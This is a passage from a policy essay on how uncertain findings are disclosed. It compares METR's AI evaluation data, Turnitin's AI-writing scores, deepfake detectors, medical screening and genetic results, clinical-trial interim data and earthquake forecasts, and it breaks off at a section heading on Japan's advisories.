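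Secrecy would also have deprived METR of some of its best critics. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous forum user and Naam is a writer and investor, so a vetting process based on credentials and confidentiality might well have rejected both. The March note tested a type of curve that another outsider, Gus Hamilton, had already fitted to METR's public data. Nguyen and Fithian might have passed vetting, but only if someone had thought to ask them. However, the March note does not credit an outsider with finding the software mistake, and METR's staff identified many of the other weaknesses themselves.

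METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which stops developers from training models on them, but it releases the analysis code and the results of the runs. Outsiders can therefore refit the curves without seeing the questions. Of the four parts of a result, METR published the finding, the conclusion and the numbers, including their uncertainty, and restricted part of the evidence to deal with the hazard of models being trained on the tasks.

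METR's scores for individual models attracted most of the excitement, but the trend calculated from them is more robust. If METR had published only the trend, nobody outside METR could have checked that the doubling time holds when the method changes, and the public would have had to take the most influential claim on trust.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same month, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding, which Newsroom America describes as a possible doubling of the pace of progress, still caused public alarm. Readers could not reanalyse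 the redacted evidence, whereas the time horizon update drew a detailed outside reanalysis within nine days.

### Turnitin's hidden scores

Turnitin, whose software checks student work for many schools and universities, launched its AI-writing detector in April 2023. It gives each document a score, which is the percentage of the text that it attributes to AI. Turnitin claimed that the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents, but this applied only to scores of 20% or more. Within weeks, the company reported that false positives were more common at lower scores and began marking those scores with an asterisk.

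In July 2024 Turnitin stopped showing AI-writing scores from 1% to 19%. Its reports now show an asterisk instead of a number for documents in this range and no longer highlight the suspect passages. Turnitin says it made the change because false positives are more frequent in this range and teachers might misinterpret the score.

In April 2023, when the detector was new, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* tested it on 16 writing samples, some by high school students, some by ChatGPT and some mixed. It got more than half at least partly wrong and attributed 8% of one student's original essay to AI. The current rule would hide that 8% from her teacher, which suggests that it protects students like her.

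There is a stronger case for hiding such a score than for hiding a time horizon. A teacher learns almost nothing useful from a score of 8%, particularly in a class where few students use AI and the positive predictive value is low. If the teacher misreads it, one student suffers the consequences, and no statistician will publish a correction.

But a teacher who sees an asterisk where other students have 0% still learns that the detector found something, even though Turnitin hides the score and the highlighting. Some teachers will ignore the asterisk, as Turnitin intends, and others may imagine a score worse than 8%. Without the highlighting, they can't see whether the suspect passage was only a quotation or a stock definition. Showing every score below 20% as zero would remove the clue, but Turnitin would then be telling teachers that the detector had found nothing when it had.

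Any cutoff also makes the scores just above it look more reliable than they are. A document at 19% gets no number, while one at 20% gets a number with highlighted text, though the evidence for both is almost the same. A 20% threshold would not have protected the Maryland student whose teacher accused her over a score of 30.76%.

At higher scores, Turnitin shows the AI report to teachers and administrators but not, by default, to students, though a teacher can download a copy and share it. A student whose teacher doesn't share it may not know which sentences the detector flagged. Because Turnitin sells to institutions, she probably can't run her earlier essays through the same detector to see whether it often flags her style. She can offer drafts, notes or an edit history, or explain the essay in person. This may persuade the teacher that she wrote it, but it doesn't show what was wrong with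 the score.

Even the full report would leave much unexplained. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, partly because the company had not explained in detail how it identifies AI-written text. The university also noted that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so a 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

Giving every student free use of the detector before a deadline would help them beat it, because they could check their work against it. That concern no longer applies once a teacher has accused a student, because she has already handed in the text and can't change it. Showing her the report does little to make the detector easier to beat, while refusing leaves her to answer evidence she hasn't seen.

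### Restricted deepfake detection

*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) examines the conflict between access and security in tools for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI. It draws on consultations with people from universities, technology platforms, news organisations and civil society. The dilemma is that the more accessible a detector becomes, the easier it is to get around. Restricting it to a few people keeps it effective for longer, but then most of the people who need to check a video can't use it.

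An organisation could release a detector's code and training data, only let people submit files and receive an answer, or keep the tool's existence secret. Opponents range from amateurs who will give up at the first obstacle to well-funded groups that can build their own tools. The paper concludes that no single approach is best. Its argument for restricting access is based on misuse, so it would apply even to a detector that never made a mistake. The public might also misread an uncertain score, which is a separate reason for restriction and might call for a different remedy.

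An AI-image detector's error in October 2023 shows that this second risk is real. In the first days of the war between Israel and Hamas, the Israeli government published a photograph that it said showed the burnt body of a baby killed by Hamas. Someone ran the picture through AI or Not, a free online detector, which labelled it as AI-generated. Screenshots of the result spread widely on social media as proof that Israel had faked the image. 404 Media asked Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at Berkeley, to examine the picture, and he found no sign that AI had made it. He pointed to its consistent shadows and other details that image generators of the time often got wrong.

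The screenshots showed the detector's verdict without an error rate, and many of the people who shared them had a political reason to believe it. Stating the error rate might have made some of them hesitate. Restricting access to the detector would have prevented these screenshots, but the same people could still have called the photograph fake without evidence, and fewer outsiders could have tested the tool and shown how unreliable it was.

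WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force since 2023. The Force takes suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers and passes them to forensic specialists and companies that donate their time. The journalist gets a judgment and the reasons for it from people who have examined the file, whereas a public detector would give only a score.

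Three early cases involved audio clips that somebody had dismissed as fake. The specialists concluded with near certainty that a clip from Sudan was authentic. They could not decide whether one from West Africa was real, because it had background noise and the audio, taken from social media, was of poor quality. In the third case, a politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu said that leaked recordings of him were AI fabrications. The specialists built a model of his voice from almost an hour of genuine speech and concluded that the recordings were at least partly real. An automatic detector would probably have produced a number for all three cases. For the West African clip, "we can't tell" was more useful than a number, because it gave an editor a reason not to publish a claim that the clip was real or fake.

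This expert help is scarce and unevenly spread. A service that depends on donated expert time can accept only a small share of suspicious files, and local reporters can only ask if they know it exists. Large news organisations can buy commercial tools or phone a specialist, while small ones are more likely to use a free detector. WITNESS has pointed out that detectors tend to work worst on the material local reporters often have, including compressed files from messaging apps and speech in languages that were rare in the training data. The people with the least access to experts therefore get the least reliable scores. An ordinary person who appears in a fake video usually can't refer the case to one of these services.

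Google first restricted access to its AI watermark detection, then opened it to the public within months. Its SynthID system adds an invisible watermark to images, audio, video and text from Google's AI models. In May 2025 the company announced SynthID Detector, a website that looks for the watermark and indicates which parts of a file contain it. Google opened the site to early testers and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. In November 2025 it added an image check to its Gemini app, where any user could upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI had made it. It added a video check in December.

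A watermark check raises fewer worries about false alarms than a detector that guesses from an image's appearance, since ordinary photographs do not contain the mark. The danger lies in misreading a negative result. If Gemini finds no watermark, the picture may be genuine, may come from another company's model, or may have lost its mark. Taking "no SynthID found" to mean "real" is therefore a serious mistake, and wider access lets more people make it. Google could reduce this risk without helping forgers by listing those possibilities next to every negative result.

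### What the three cases can show

Nobody assigned these scores to different disclosure rules at random, and the scores differ in many other ways. A time horizon describes a company's product, a Turnitin score can damage one student's record, and a deepfake verdict may have to come within hours, before a video spreads. METR also had staff willing to publish notes on the weaknesses of their own work. A less candid organisation could release the same data and benefit much less.

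Counting known mistakes would make secrecy look better than it is. Anyone can find a misleading headline about METR's chart, but there is no public record when a teacher reads too much into an asterisk or a forensic service turns a journalist away. A restrictive rule may have few recorded failures only because few people could record them.

The cases are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. METR's critics did useful work with the run results but without most of the test questions, so releasing only part of the material can still be useful. The false verdict on the photograph from Israel shows that a public score can mislead a large audience, but not how often this happens or whether a better label would have prevented it.

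Turnitin's decision in July 2024 to hide scores below 20% comes closest to a natural experiment. A university that kept records of its misconduct cases could compare accusations before and after the change. If hiding the scores worked, cases based on scores below 20% should have become rarer, while those based on higher scores stayed about the same. A fall in both would suggest another cause, such as teachers no longer trusting detectors.

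## What does medical screening show about giving people uncertain results?

Medicine has better records than Turnitin of what happens when a disclosure rule changes. Many US hospitals used to delay sensitive test results so that a doctor could read them first. In 2021 a federal rule made hospitals release nearly all results immediately, and researchers measured how patients and clinicians responded. Decades of studies also show how warnings based on weak evidence affect healthy people.

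### What follows a false alarm

England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, or breast X-ray, every three years. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, about 9 for every 1,000 women. About 4 in 100 women need further tests, according to the leaflet they receive, *Your guide to NHS breast screening*. So of every 1,000 women screened, about 40 are called back for further tests, of whom about 9 have cancer and 31 don't. The positive predictive value, the share of women called back who have cancer, is therefore about 23%.

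*Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* followed women in the south of the Netherlands, where 76% of referrals were false alarms. Of the women with false alarms, 69.8% needed only more imaging, 28.4% had a needle biopsy and 1.8% had a surgical biopsy. The last three rows of the table are based on the assumption that false alarms in England lead to the same tests in the same proportions.

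| Outcome | Women per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|
| No further tests | 960 |
| Further tests, cancer found | 9 |
| Further tests, false alarm | 31 |
| False alarm: more imaging only | about 22 |
| False alarm: needle biopsy | about 9 |
| False alarm: surgical biopsy | fewer than 1 |

In a 2013 Danish study, Brodersen and Siersma found that women who had a false alarm still reported worse psychological effects three years later than women with a normal mammogram. In the Dutch study, though, 81% of women with a false alarm returned to the screening programme, and 91% had another mammogram if those ordered by a doctor are included.

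Screening can also lead to needless treatment even when it correctly detects cancer. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, but doctors can't reliably tell which, so they offer treatment for all of them. Detecting one of these harmless cancers is called overdiagnosis. The NHS leaflet names it as the main risk of screening but doesn't say how common it is. An independent UK review in 2012 estimated that screening overdiagnoses about three women for every death from breast cancer it prevents.

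The number of false alarms depends partly on how suspicious an image must look before a clinic calls a woman back. US clinics recall 10–12% of women at each round of breast screening, compared with about 3–7% in organised European programmes, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Over ten years of annual screening, about half of American women get at least one false alarm.

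In England, specialists read a woman's breast screening images and tell her only whether she needs further tests, not a score. Like Turnitin, the NHS withholds borderline results from the person they concern, but it has a better reason to, because a woman just above the threshold gets a more accurate test, whereas a student just above Turnitin's may be accused of cheating. The NHS also gives every woman the natural frequencies before she decides whether to attend.

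### How US patients came to see results first

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used to have a formal system of tiered disclosure, which delayed test results according to how likely they were to be misread or to upset people (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2025, *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging*). Basic blood chemistry appeared in the patient's online account, or portal, immediately. Thyroid results appeared after one day, radiology reports after three, tests for sexually transmitted infections after seven, and pathology reports after 14. The Frontier Model Forum instead sorts AI results by how dangerous they are to publish.

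The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, ended such systems. Its rule against "information blocking" took effect in April 2021 and requires hospitals to give patients electronic access to their results without delay. *FAQ Topics* (2021), which is federal guidance, states that a hospital can't hold back all routine results for several days so that doctors can check them. A doctor may withhold a result from a particular patient only if doing so substantially reduces a risk to someone's life or physical safety, so a doctor can't withhold it just to prevent distress.

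Vanderbilt stopped delaying the release of certain test results to patients in January 2021, and *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients* (Steitz, Sulieman et al., 2021) compared the periods before and after. Among results in the previously delayed categories, the share that patients saw before their clinicians did rose from 10.4% to 40.3%. The median daily number of messages that patients sent within six hours of reading one of these results rose from 77.5 to 146. The study covered one hospital during a pandemic, so other changes may explain part of the increase. But in a study cited by *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act*, 84% of 249 practitioners reported more calls from patients after their hospital ended its delays.

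Patients mostly like the new rule. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 8,139 people who used the portals of four US medical centres. Of these, 95.7% wanted results as soon as they were available, even if no clinician had reviewed them. So did 95.3% of those whose results were not normal. Seeing the result made 16.5% of this group more worried, compared with 5.0% of people with normal results. Only 19% of those invited took part, and they were mostly white and well educated, so the survey may overstate support.

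Suresh, Steitz and colleagues found even less distress in a larger survey, *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (October 2026). They questioned 13,898 Vanderbilt patients and checked their records to confirm that they had viewed results. Only 4.6% said they felt more anxious afterwards. Increased anxiety was not significantly associated with abnormal results in general, but it was associated with tests that could diagnose cancer (odds ratio 1.55). Even among people whose anxiety had increased, 80% planned to look at future results immediately.

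The two surveys had different findings about abnormal results, perhaps because they defined "abnormal" differently. Patients in the 2023 survey reported whether their result was normal, while the 2026 researchers used medical records, which showed at least one abnormal result for 68% of patients. Many of those abnormalities were probably trivial, and patients may have known it.

Delay can also harm patients psychologically. In the 2026 survey, 28% were at least somewhat anxious while waiting. Steitz and colleagues examined portal logs for 290,349 patients and found that people checked for results that hadn't arrived yet in 26% of cases, and in 39% for tests in the old 14-day category.

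The old tiers also may not have identified patients who needed help very well. In the logs, patients messaged a clinician within a day of reading 16% of results from the immediate-release category, but 10% of those from the 14-day category. How sensitive a test's subject is may matter less than how anxious the patient tends to be, which a rule based on test type can't take into account.

### State exceptions for cancer and genetic tests

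Several states have brought back a short delay for the most frightening results. The federal rule permits this because it doesn't treat a delay required by state law as information blocking. Kentucky introduced a 72-hour hold in April 2022 (Justia, *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes*, 2025), and Texas followed in September 2025. Both laws cover scans and pathology reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer, and tests that could reveal genetic markers.

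The Texas law applies only to electronic release, so a doctor can still phone the patient immediately, according to Reed Smith's *Texas Senate Bill No. 922*. Virginia's version, in the Code of Virginia's *Disclosure of laboratory test results* (2026), lets patients ask for their results early. A similar Colorado bill passed the state Senate but stalled in a House committee in May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care* (2026).

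In October 2025, AMGA, which represents medical groups, asked the federal government to recognise emotional harm as a reason to delay releasing test results. TechTarget's *Do information blocking, test result rules hurt patients?* reports that AMGA members had described patients who misread a result and then left emergency departments against medical advice or went to them unnecessarily. These are anecdotes, but surveys of anxiety would miss this kind of harm.

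The state laws fit the evidence fairly well for cancer, the one category that Suresh and colleagues linked to greater anxiety. But the laws sort results by how bad the news might be rather than how likely it is to be wrong. A three-day hold also helps only if a clinician uses the time to read the result and call the patient. This doesn't require a long delay, and the patient eventually gets the whole report.

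### Genetic variants that nobody can yet interpret

A genetic test may find a difference in someone's DNA whose effect on health is unknown. Laboratories call this a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). It is probably medicine's closest equivalent to a low-confidence AI finding, because the laboratory can be sure the variant is there without knowing whether it affects health.

Laboratories in many countries use guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics to sort variants into five classes. They consider how common the variant is in healthy people, whether it occurs in sick relatives, and whether it damages the gene's function in laboratory tests. In 2018 Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the rules for combining this evidence work much like a calculation of odds:

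$$\text{final odds} = \frac{1}{9} \times e_1 \times e_2 \times \dots$$

The 1/9 is the starting odds that the variant is harmful, equivalent to a probability of 10%. Each piece of evidence that the variant is harmful multiplies the odds by a factor $e$, which is about 2.1 for "supporting" evidence, 4.3 for "moderate", 18.7 for "strong" and 350 for "very strong". Evidence that the variant is harmless divides the odds instead.

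| Class | Probability that the variant is harmful |
|---|---|
| Pathogenic | Over 99% |
| Likely pathogenic | 90–99% |
| Uncertain significance | 10–90% |
| Likely benign | 0.1–10% |
| Benign | Under 0.1% |

One strong and one moderate piece of evidence raise the odds about 81-fold to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, which is just enough for "likely pathogenic". If the second piece is supporting rather than moderate, the probability is about 81% and the variant stays uncertain. A variant with a probability of 15% gets the same label, so a patient who reads only "uncertain significance" can't tell whether the variant is probably pathogenic or probably benign.

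Uncertain results are common in medical screening. *Diagnostic yield and clinical relevance of expanded germline genetic testing* covers 6,941 people tested for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer. Of these, 806 had a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant and another 625 had only uncertain variants.

Laboratories later change the classification of 3.6% to 12.4% of hereditary cancer variants, according to recent estimates in *Exploring the impact of the reclassification of a hereditary cancer syndrome gene*. *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* cites a figure of about 6% across ClinVar, a public database of variants, as of January 2023.

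Researchers who deliberately re-examine old results find more changes. *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases* reassessed 1,425 variants reported between 2012 and 2021. The number classified as uncertain fell from 1,136 to 925, while the number classified as "likely pathogenic", a label doctors normally act on, fell from 226 to 77. The more confident label was therefore less stable than the uncertain one, although some of the original reports were older than the current guidelines, which date from 2015.

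Most uncertain variants in breast cancer genes eventually turn out to be harmless in people of European ancestry, but it is less clear whether this is true of other groups (Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues, 2025, *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*).

Reclassifying an uncertain result helps only if someone tells the patient. The laboratory that tested the 6,941 people flags its uncertain findings for review every two years. *Re-evaluation of variants of uncertain significance in patients with hereditary arrhythmogenic disorders* recommends a review at least every five years, but notes that clinics often have no organised way to recall patients.

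### Who misreads an uncertain variant

Laboratories report uncertain genetic variants to the clinician who ordered the test, and the patient may now see the report at the same time. In *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*, Bell, Pipito and colleagues (2026) surveyed 153 people tested for hereditary cancer at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. Before the test, each person could choose to have the results released immediately or ask to hear from a clinician first.

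Of the 17 people with an uncertain variant, seven reported that their result was negative, and none of those whose only finding was an uncertain variant thought it was positive. With so few people, the confidence interval for the share who mistook their result for negative runs from about 18% to 67%. This mistake does little immediate harm, because doctors shouldn't act on an uncertain variant anyway. But someone who believes the test found nothing has no reason to ask later whether the laboratory has reclassified the variant.

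People who first saw their results online identified them correctly about as often (92%) as people who heard them from a clinician (90%). This is weak evidence that immediate release is harmless, because 70% of the online group had spoken to a genetic counsellor by the time they answered.

Of the 113 people who had chosen immediate release, only 20 (18%) would choose to see a result without a clinician's input next time. This may partly reflect a new option in the survey rather than regret. People could choose to get the result online with a message from a clinician, which counsellors hadn't routinely offered. This was the most popular choice for future tests, just ahead of a phone call.

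Experts have made more damaging mistakes. In a 2017 US study by Kurian and colleagues, between a quarter and a half of breast surgeons, depending on how many patients they treated, said they managed women with an uncertain variant in a BRCA gene the same way as women with a harmful one. Harmful BRCA variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and some women who have them choose to have healthy breasts or ovaries removed. Treating an uncertain variant as harmful can therefore lead to major surgery without good reason.

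In 2016 Ackerman and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described a family in which a boy had died suddenly. Doctors tested his brother, found a rare variant in a heart gene and blamed it for the death. The brother received an implanted defibrillator, and other relatives were told they had the same disease. Later tests showed that the dead boy had not carried the variant and that it didn't impair the gene. *Beyond Conventional Autopsy*, a 2026 review of genetic testing after sudden death, advises doctors not to use an uncertain variant to guide the care of healthy relatives.

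Showing uncertain variants only to doctors would not have prevented either mistake. The surgeons and the family's doctors needed to know what not to do with the result.

### The 23andMe decisions

In November 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered 23andMe, which sold genetic tests directly to the public, to stop marketing its health reports. The FDA had not received enough evidence that the company's $99 saliva test, which covered 254 diseases and conditions, was accurate. The agency worried that a woman might have surgery because of a false positive for a BRCA variant, or that someone might change the dose of a prescribed drug without asking a doctor.

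23andMe stopped giving health reports to new customers but still let them download their raw genetic data. This reversed the usual order of tiered disclosure, because the public got the raw data without an explanation of it. Some customers used other websites to interpret their data. In 2018, Tandy-Connor and colleagues at Ambry Genetics, a clinical laboratory, checked variants that 49 patients had found in raw data from consumer tests, and 40% of the variants were false positives.

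The FDA changed course in April 2017 and authorised 23andMe to report genetic risk for ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's. The company had to show that the tests were accurate and that ordinary users could understand the reports. In its study, users understood more than 90% of the information. The authorisation didn't cover diagnostic tests that patients might use as the sole basis for a major treatment decision, such as having healthy breasts removed. In 2018 the FDA allowed a report on three BRCA variants, with a warning against basing treatment decisions on it alone.

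The FDA had stopped guessing how well the public understood and made the company measure it. An AI developer could do the same by giving a draft summary of a safety finding to a few hundred people and asking them how often the model misbehaved and how sure the testers were. If most readers answered incorrectly, the developer could rewrite the summary and test it again. A good score wouldn't prove that readers would act sensibly, because someone can answer every question about a risk correctly and still overreact to it.

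### Why only a committee sees a trial's early results

Clinical trials provide the clearest case for showing immature data only to experts. A large trial may run for years, so a data monitoring committee checks along the way that the treatment isn't hurting people. The committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the company paying for the trial. It sees the results for each treatment group, which are normally hidden from the company, the trial's doctors and the patients.

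One reason for secrecy is that early results fluctuate, and anyone who keeps looking will eventually see something striking. Suppose a drug has no effect. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, but five tests spread evenly through the trial have about a 14% chance of at least one. Statisticians deal with this by demanding much stronger evidence early on. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, a trial with $K$ planned looks stops at look $k$ only if the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, exceeds

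$$z_k = c\sqrt{K/k}$$

The constant $c$ keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For five looks it is about 2.04.

| Look | Difference needed to stop, in standard errors | How often chance alone would produce it at that look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

The other reason is that publishing early results can ruin the trial. If patients heard that the new drug was ahead, some in the comparison group would drop out to get it, and doctors would hesitate to enrol anyone else. The trial might then never collect enough data to show whether the early lead was real.

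This happened to a trial testing whether the weight-loss drug Contrave was safe for the heart. In March 2015 its maker, Orexigen, made interim results public through a patent. The results covered the first quarter of the planned number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, with 35 cases in the drug group and 59 in the placebo group. This looked like a 41% reduction in risk. In 2016 Nissen and colleagues, who ran the trial, published the figures from the halfway point, which were 90 and 102. The drug group had done worse in the second quarter of the data, with 55 cases to 43. The trial ended early without establishing whether the drug was safe for the heart.

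Whether data are too immature to use depends on the question. The FDA had already used the same interim data when it approved Contrave in 2014. It only needed to know whether the drug might double the risk, and 35 cases against 59 were enough to rule that out. But there were far too few cases to show that the drug protected the heart.

Patients can accept this secrecy because the rules limit it. The researchers set the stopping rule before they see any data, the committee can recommend ending the trial if it is harming people, and the researchers are due to publish the results at the end. However, in 2020 DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% of trials covered by a US reporting law had posted their results on time.

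An AI tester who has done 100 of 1,000 planned runs could reasonably withhold 3 bad outcomes until the rest are finished, which may take only days. The precedent doesn't justify withholding results if a developer never set a sample size or a publication date, or decides for itself when the data are mature. It is also weaker once a model is on the market, because millions of people may be using the model while its testers wait for more data, whereas few people outside a trial usually take an experimental drug.

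### How an AI finding differs from a patient's result

A patient has a personal claim to her test result because it describes her own body and she will live with the consequences, but no member of the public has that kind of claim to a result about an AI model. The argument for telling the public is that the model could affect anyone, including people who never agreed to use it. A woman who dislikes the odds in the NHS leaflet can decline a mammogram, but people often can't avoid a model that their bank or employer uses. We therefore can't use the patient surveys, which found strong support for immediate release, to estimate how many people want to see uncertain AI results.

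Patients also usually have someone to ask. In the 2023 survey, Steitz and colleagues found that 87% of people who had reviewed results heard from a clinician about them. This may be one reason so few became more worried. Someone who reads that a model misbehaved in 3 of 100 runs has no equivalent of a doctor, and may get an explanation only from the developer or social media.

Medical screening differs from AI evaluation most in its follow-up tests. A biopsy usually settles whether a suspicious mammogram was a false alarm, so the uncertainty lasts days or weeks. More runs can settle whether a model's true failure rate is nearer 1% or 8%, but no standard test can settle whether the model behaves the same way in real use. In that respect an AI finding is more like an uncertain genetic variant, which may stay uncertain for years. Whoever publishes the finding needs a way to reach the same readers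 when its interpretation changes.

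## What do earthquake forecasts and alerts show about warning on weak evidence?

When small tremors shake a town, seismologists have no test that can show in time whether a large earthquake will follow. Officials still have to decide what to tell residents, and countries have made that choice in different ways.

An earthquake forecast gives the chance of an earthquake in some area over the coming days or longer. An early warning goes out only after a fault has begun to break, and gives people seconds of notice. Early warning works because an earthquake's first waves, which seldom shake the ground hard, travel at about 3.7 miles a second, while the more damaging waves travel at about 2.5, according to the US Geological Survey's (USGS) *Earthquake Early Warning Overview*. The damaging waves take 20 seconds to reach someone 50 miles away. If it takes five seconds to issue an alert and five more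 to deliver it over the phone network, that person has ten seconds to take cover. People close to the epicentre may get no warning at all.

Neither an earthquake forecast nor an alert predicts that an earthquake of a certain size will strike a certain place at a certain time. Nobody knows how to make such a prediction, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role*. In 2018, Congress removed developing prediction procedures from the legal duties of the USGS.

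Japan issued both kinds of warning on one night in December 2025, when a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off its northern coast. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued an early warning 4.1 seconds after detecting the first waves, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*. Less than three hours later, the agency issued an advisory that a larger earthquake might follow within a week.

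### L'Aquila, 2009

By the end of March 2009, tremors had been shaking the Italian town of L'Aquila for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake from radon measurements. On 31 March, Italy's Civil Protection Department convened the Major Risks Commission, a panel of scientific advisers. Rosen reported in *Eos* that a wiretap revealed during the later trial implicated the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public.

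At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that he could not rule one out. The public heard a more comforting message from the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis. In a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting, he said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were discharging energy. This explanation was bad physics, because an earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as one a full magnitude lower. It would take nearly 3,000 tremors of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3.

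An earthquake of that size struck before dawn on 6 April and killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. They charged him and six scientists with manslaughter.

| Court | Six scientists | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, October 2012 | Guilty, six years in prison | Guilty, six years in prison |
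| Appeal court, November 2014 | Acquitted | Guilty over 13 deaths but not over 16 others; two years, suspended |
| Supreme Court, November 2015 | Acquittals confirmed | Conviction upheld |

The trial judge found that the defendants had assessed the earthquake risk superficially and that residents had wrongly felt safe as a result, according to *Italian court acquits six convicted seismologists*. In his 943-page explanation, he also condemned their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation", as Physics World reported. Mackinnon (2014), like many news reports, described them as having faced jail "for failing to predict" the earthquake, but the courts did not blame them for that.

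The appeal judges blamed only De Bernardinis, the official who had reassured the public. They found that the six scientists had committed no crime, and the Supreme Court agreed, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from INGV, Italy's geophysics institute. The evidence against De Bernardinis was mixed. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reported that the appeal court convicted him over 13 deaths and cleared him over 16. It is hard to prove that a particular person stayed indoors because of what an official said on television.

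L'Aquila had an unplanned form of tiered disclosure. The experts discussed the uncertainty among themselves, and the public got a conclusion from an official who had spoken before that discussion. An honest summary would have been "Unlikely, but we can't rule it out", which would have left residents free to sleep in their cars. When the public gets only a conclusion, whoever writes it can leave out the doubt.

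### A hundredfold rise to one in a thousand

An accurate probability would also have been hard to use. Suppose a town's chance of a large earthquake is normally 1 in 100,000 in any week, and a swarm of tremors raises it to 1 in 1,000. An official could truthfully say that the danger has risen a hundredfold, or that there is a 99.9% chance of no large earthquake that week. Residents might all leave after hearing the first statement but take no precautions after hearing the second.

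One way to decide what to do is to compare the cost of a precaution, $C$, with the loss it would prevent if the earthquake came, $L$. With a probability of $p$, the precaution is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the town has 70,000 people and that evacuating them for a week costs $100 per person per day, or $49 million in total. Suppose also that evacuation would save 300 lives if an earthquake struck, and that the government values each life at $10 million, or $3 billion in total. Evacuation is worthwhile only if the chance of an earthquake is above 1.6%, or about 1 in 61. A town that evacuated whenever the chance reached 1 in 1,000 would leave about 1,000 times for each earthquake it escaped.

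By contrast, reminding people to keep shoes and a torch by the bed, and to know which buildings are weakest, might cost only $1 per person and save 30 lives in a large earthquake. That is worthwhile if the chance of such an earthquake is above about 1 in 4,300, so the town should do it when the tremors begin.

The hundredfold rise in this example is realistic. Jordan (2010), in *Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, wrote that short-term forecasts can sometimes put the probability at 100 to 1,000 times its long-term level. Even a thousandfold rise would bring the chance in this town to only 1 in 100, which is still too low to justify evacuation on these figures.

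### Who receives the forecasts

Two weeks after the L'Aquila earthquake, an Italian government order led Bertolaso to appoint an international commission on forecasting, with scientists from nine countries. Its final report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), recommended giving the public open, authoritative information about short-term earthquake probabilities. The commission wanted governments to set alert levels in advance, at probabilities chosen by weighing costs and benefits, and to standardise what happens at each level. It also wanted forecasters to keep testing their models against the earthquakes that occur.

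Setting the levels in advance would have helped in L'Aquila. If a published rule had stated what officials would do at a probability of 1 in 1,000, nobody would have needed a meeting to calm the public, and residents could have judged whether officials were following it.

Italy was readier to produce forecasts than to share them with the public. INGV built a system that regularly updates the chance of an earthquake across the country in the coming week, but designed it to send the results to civil protection officials rather than the public. Officials can combine the probability with what they know about local buildings, and they can prepare rescue teams without alarming residents. But residents still depend on officials to tell them about the uncertainty, as they did in 2009.

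The United States and New Zealand publish aftershock forecasts. After a significant earthquake, the USGS posts the chance of aftershocks above several magnitudes over the next day, week, month and year. New Zealand's GeoNet service began publishing similar forecasts during the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024) reviews the systems in these two countries and Italy, and reports advice from 20 forecasting experts, who agreed that forecasters should design public information together with the people who will use it.

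The public aftershock forecasts don't prove that Italy should publish its forecasts too, because aftershock forecasts are easier for the public to check. After a large earthquake, some aftershocks are almost certain, and residents feel them within hours, so they can compare a forecast of "one to five this week" with what happened. When there hasn't yet been a large earthquake, someone who reads that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of one will almost always see nothing happen, and will learn very little about whether the forecast was good.

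### Japan's advisories

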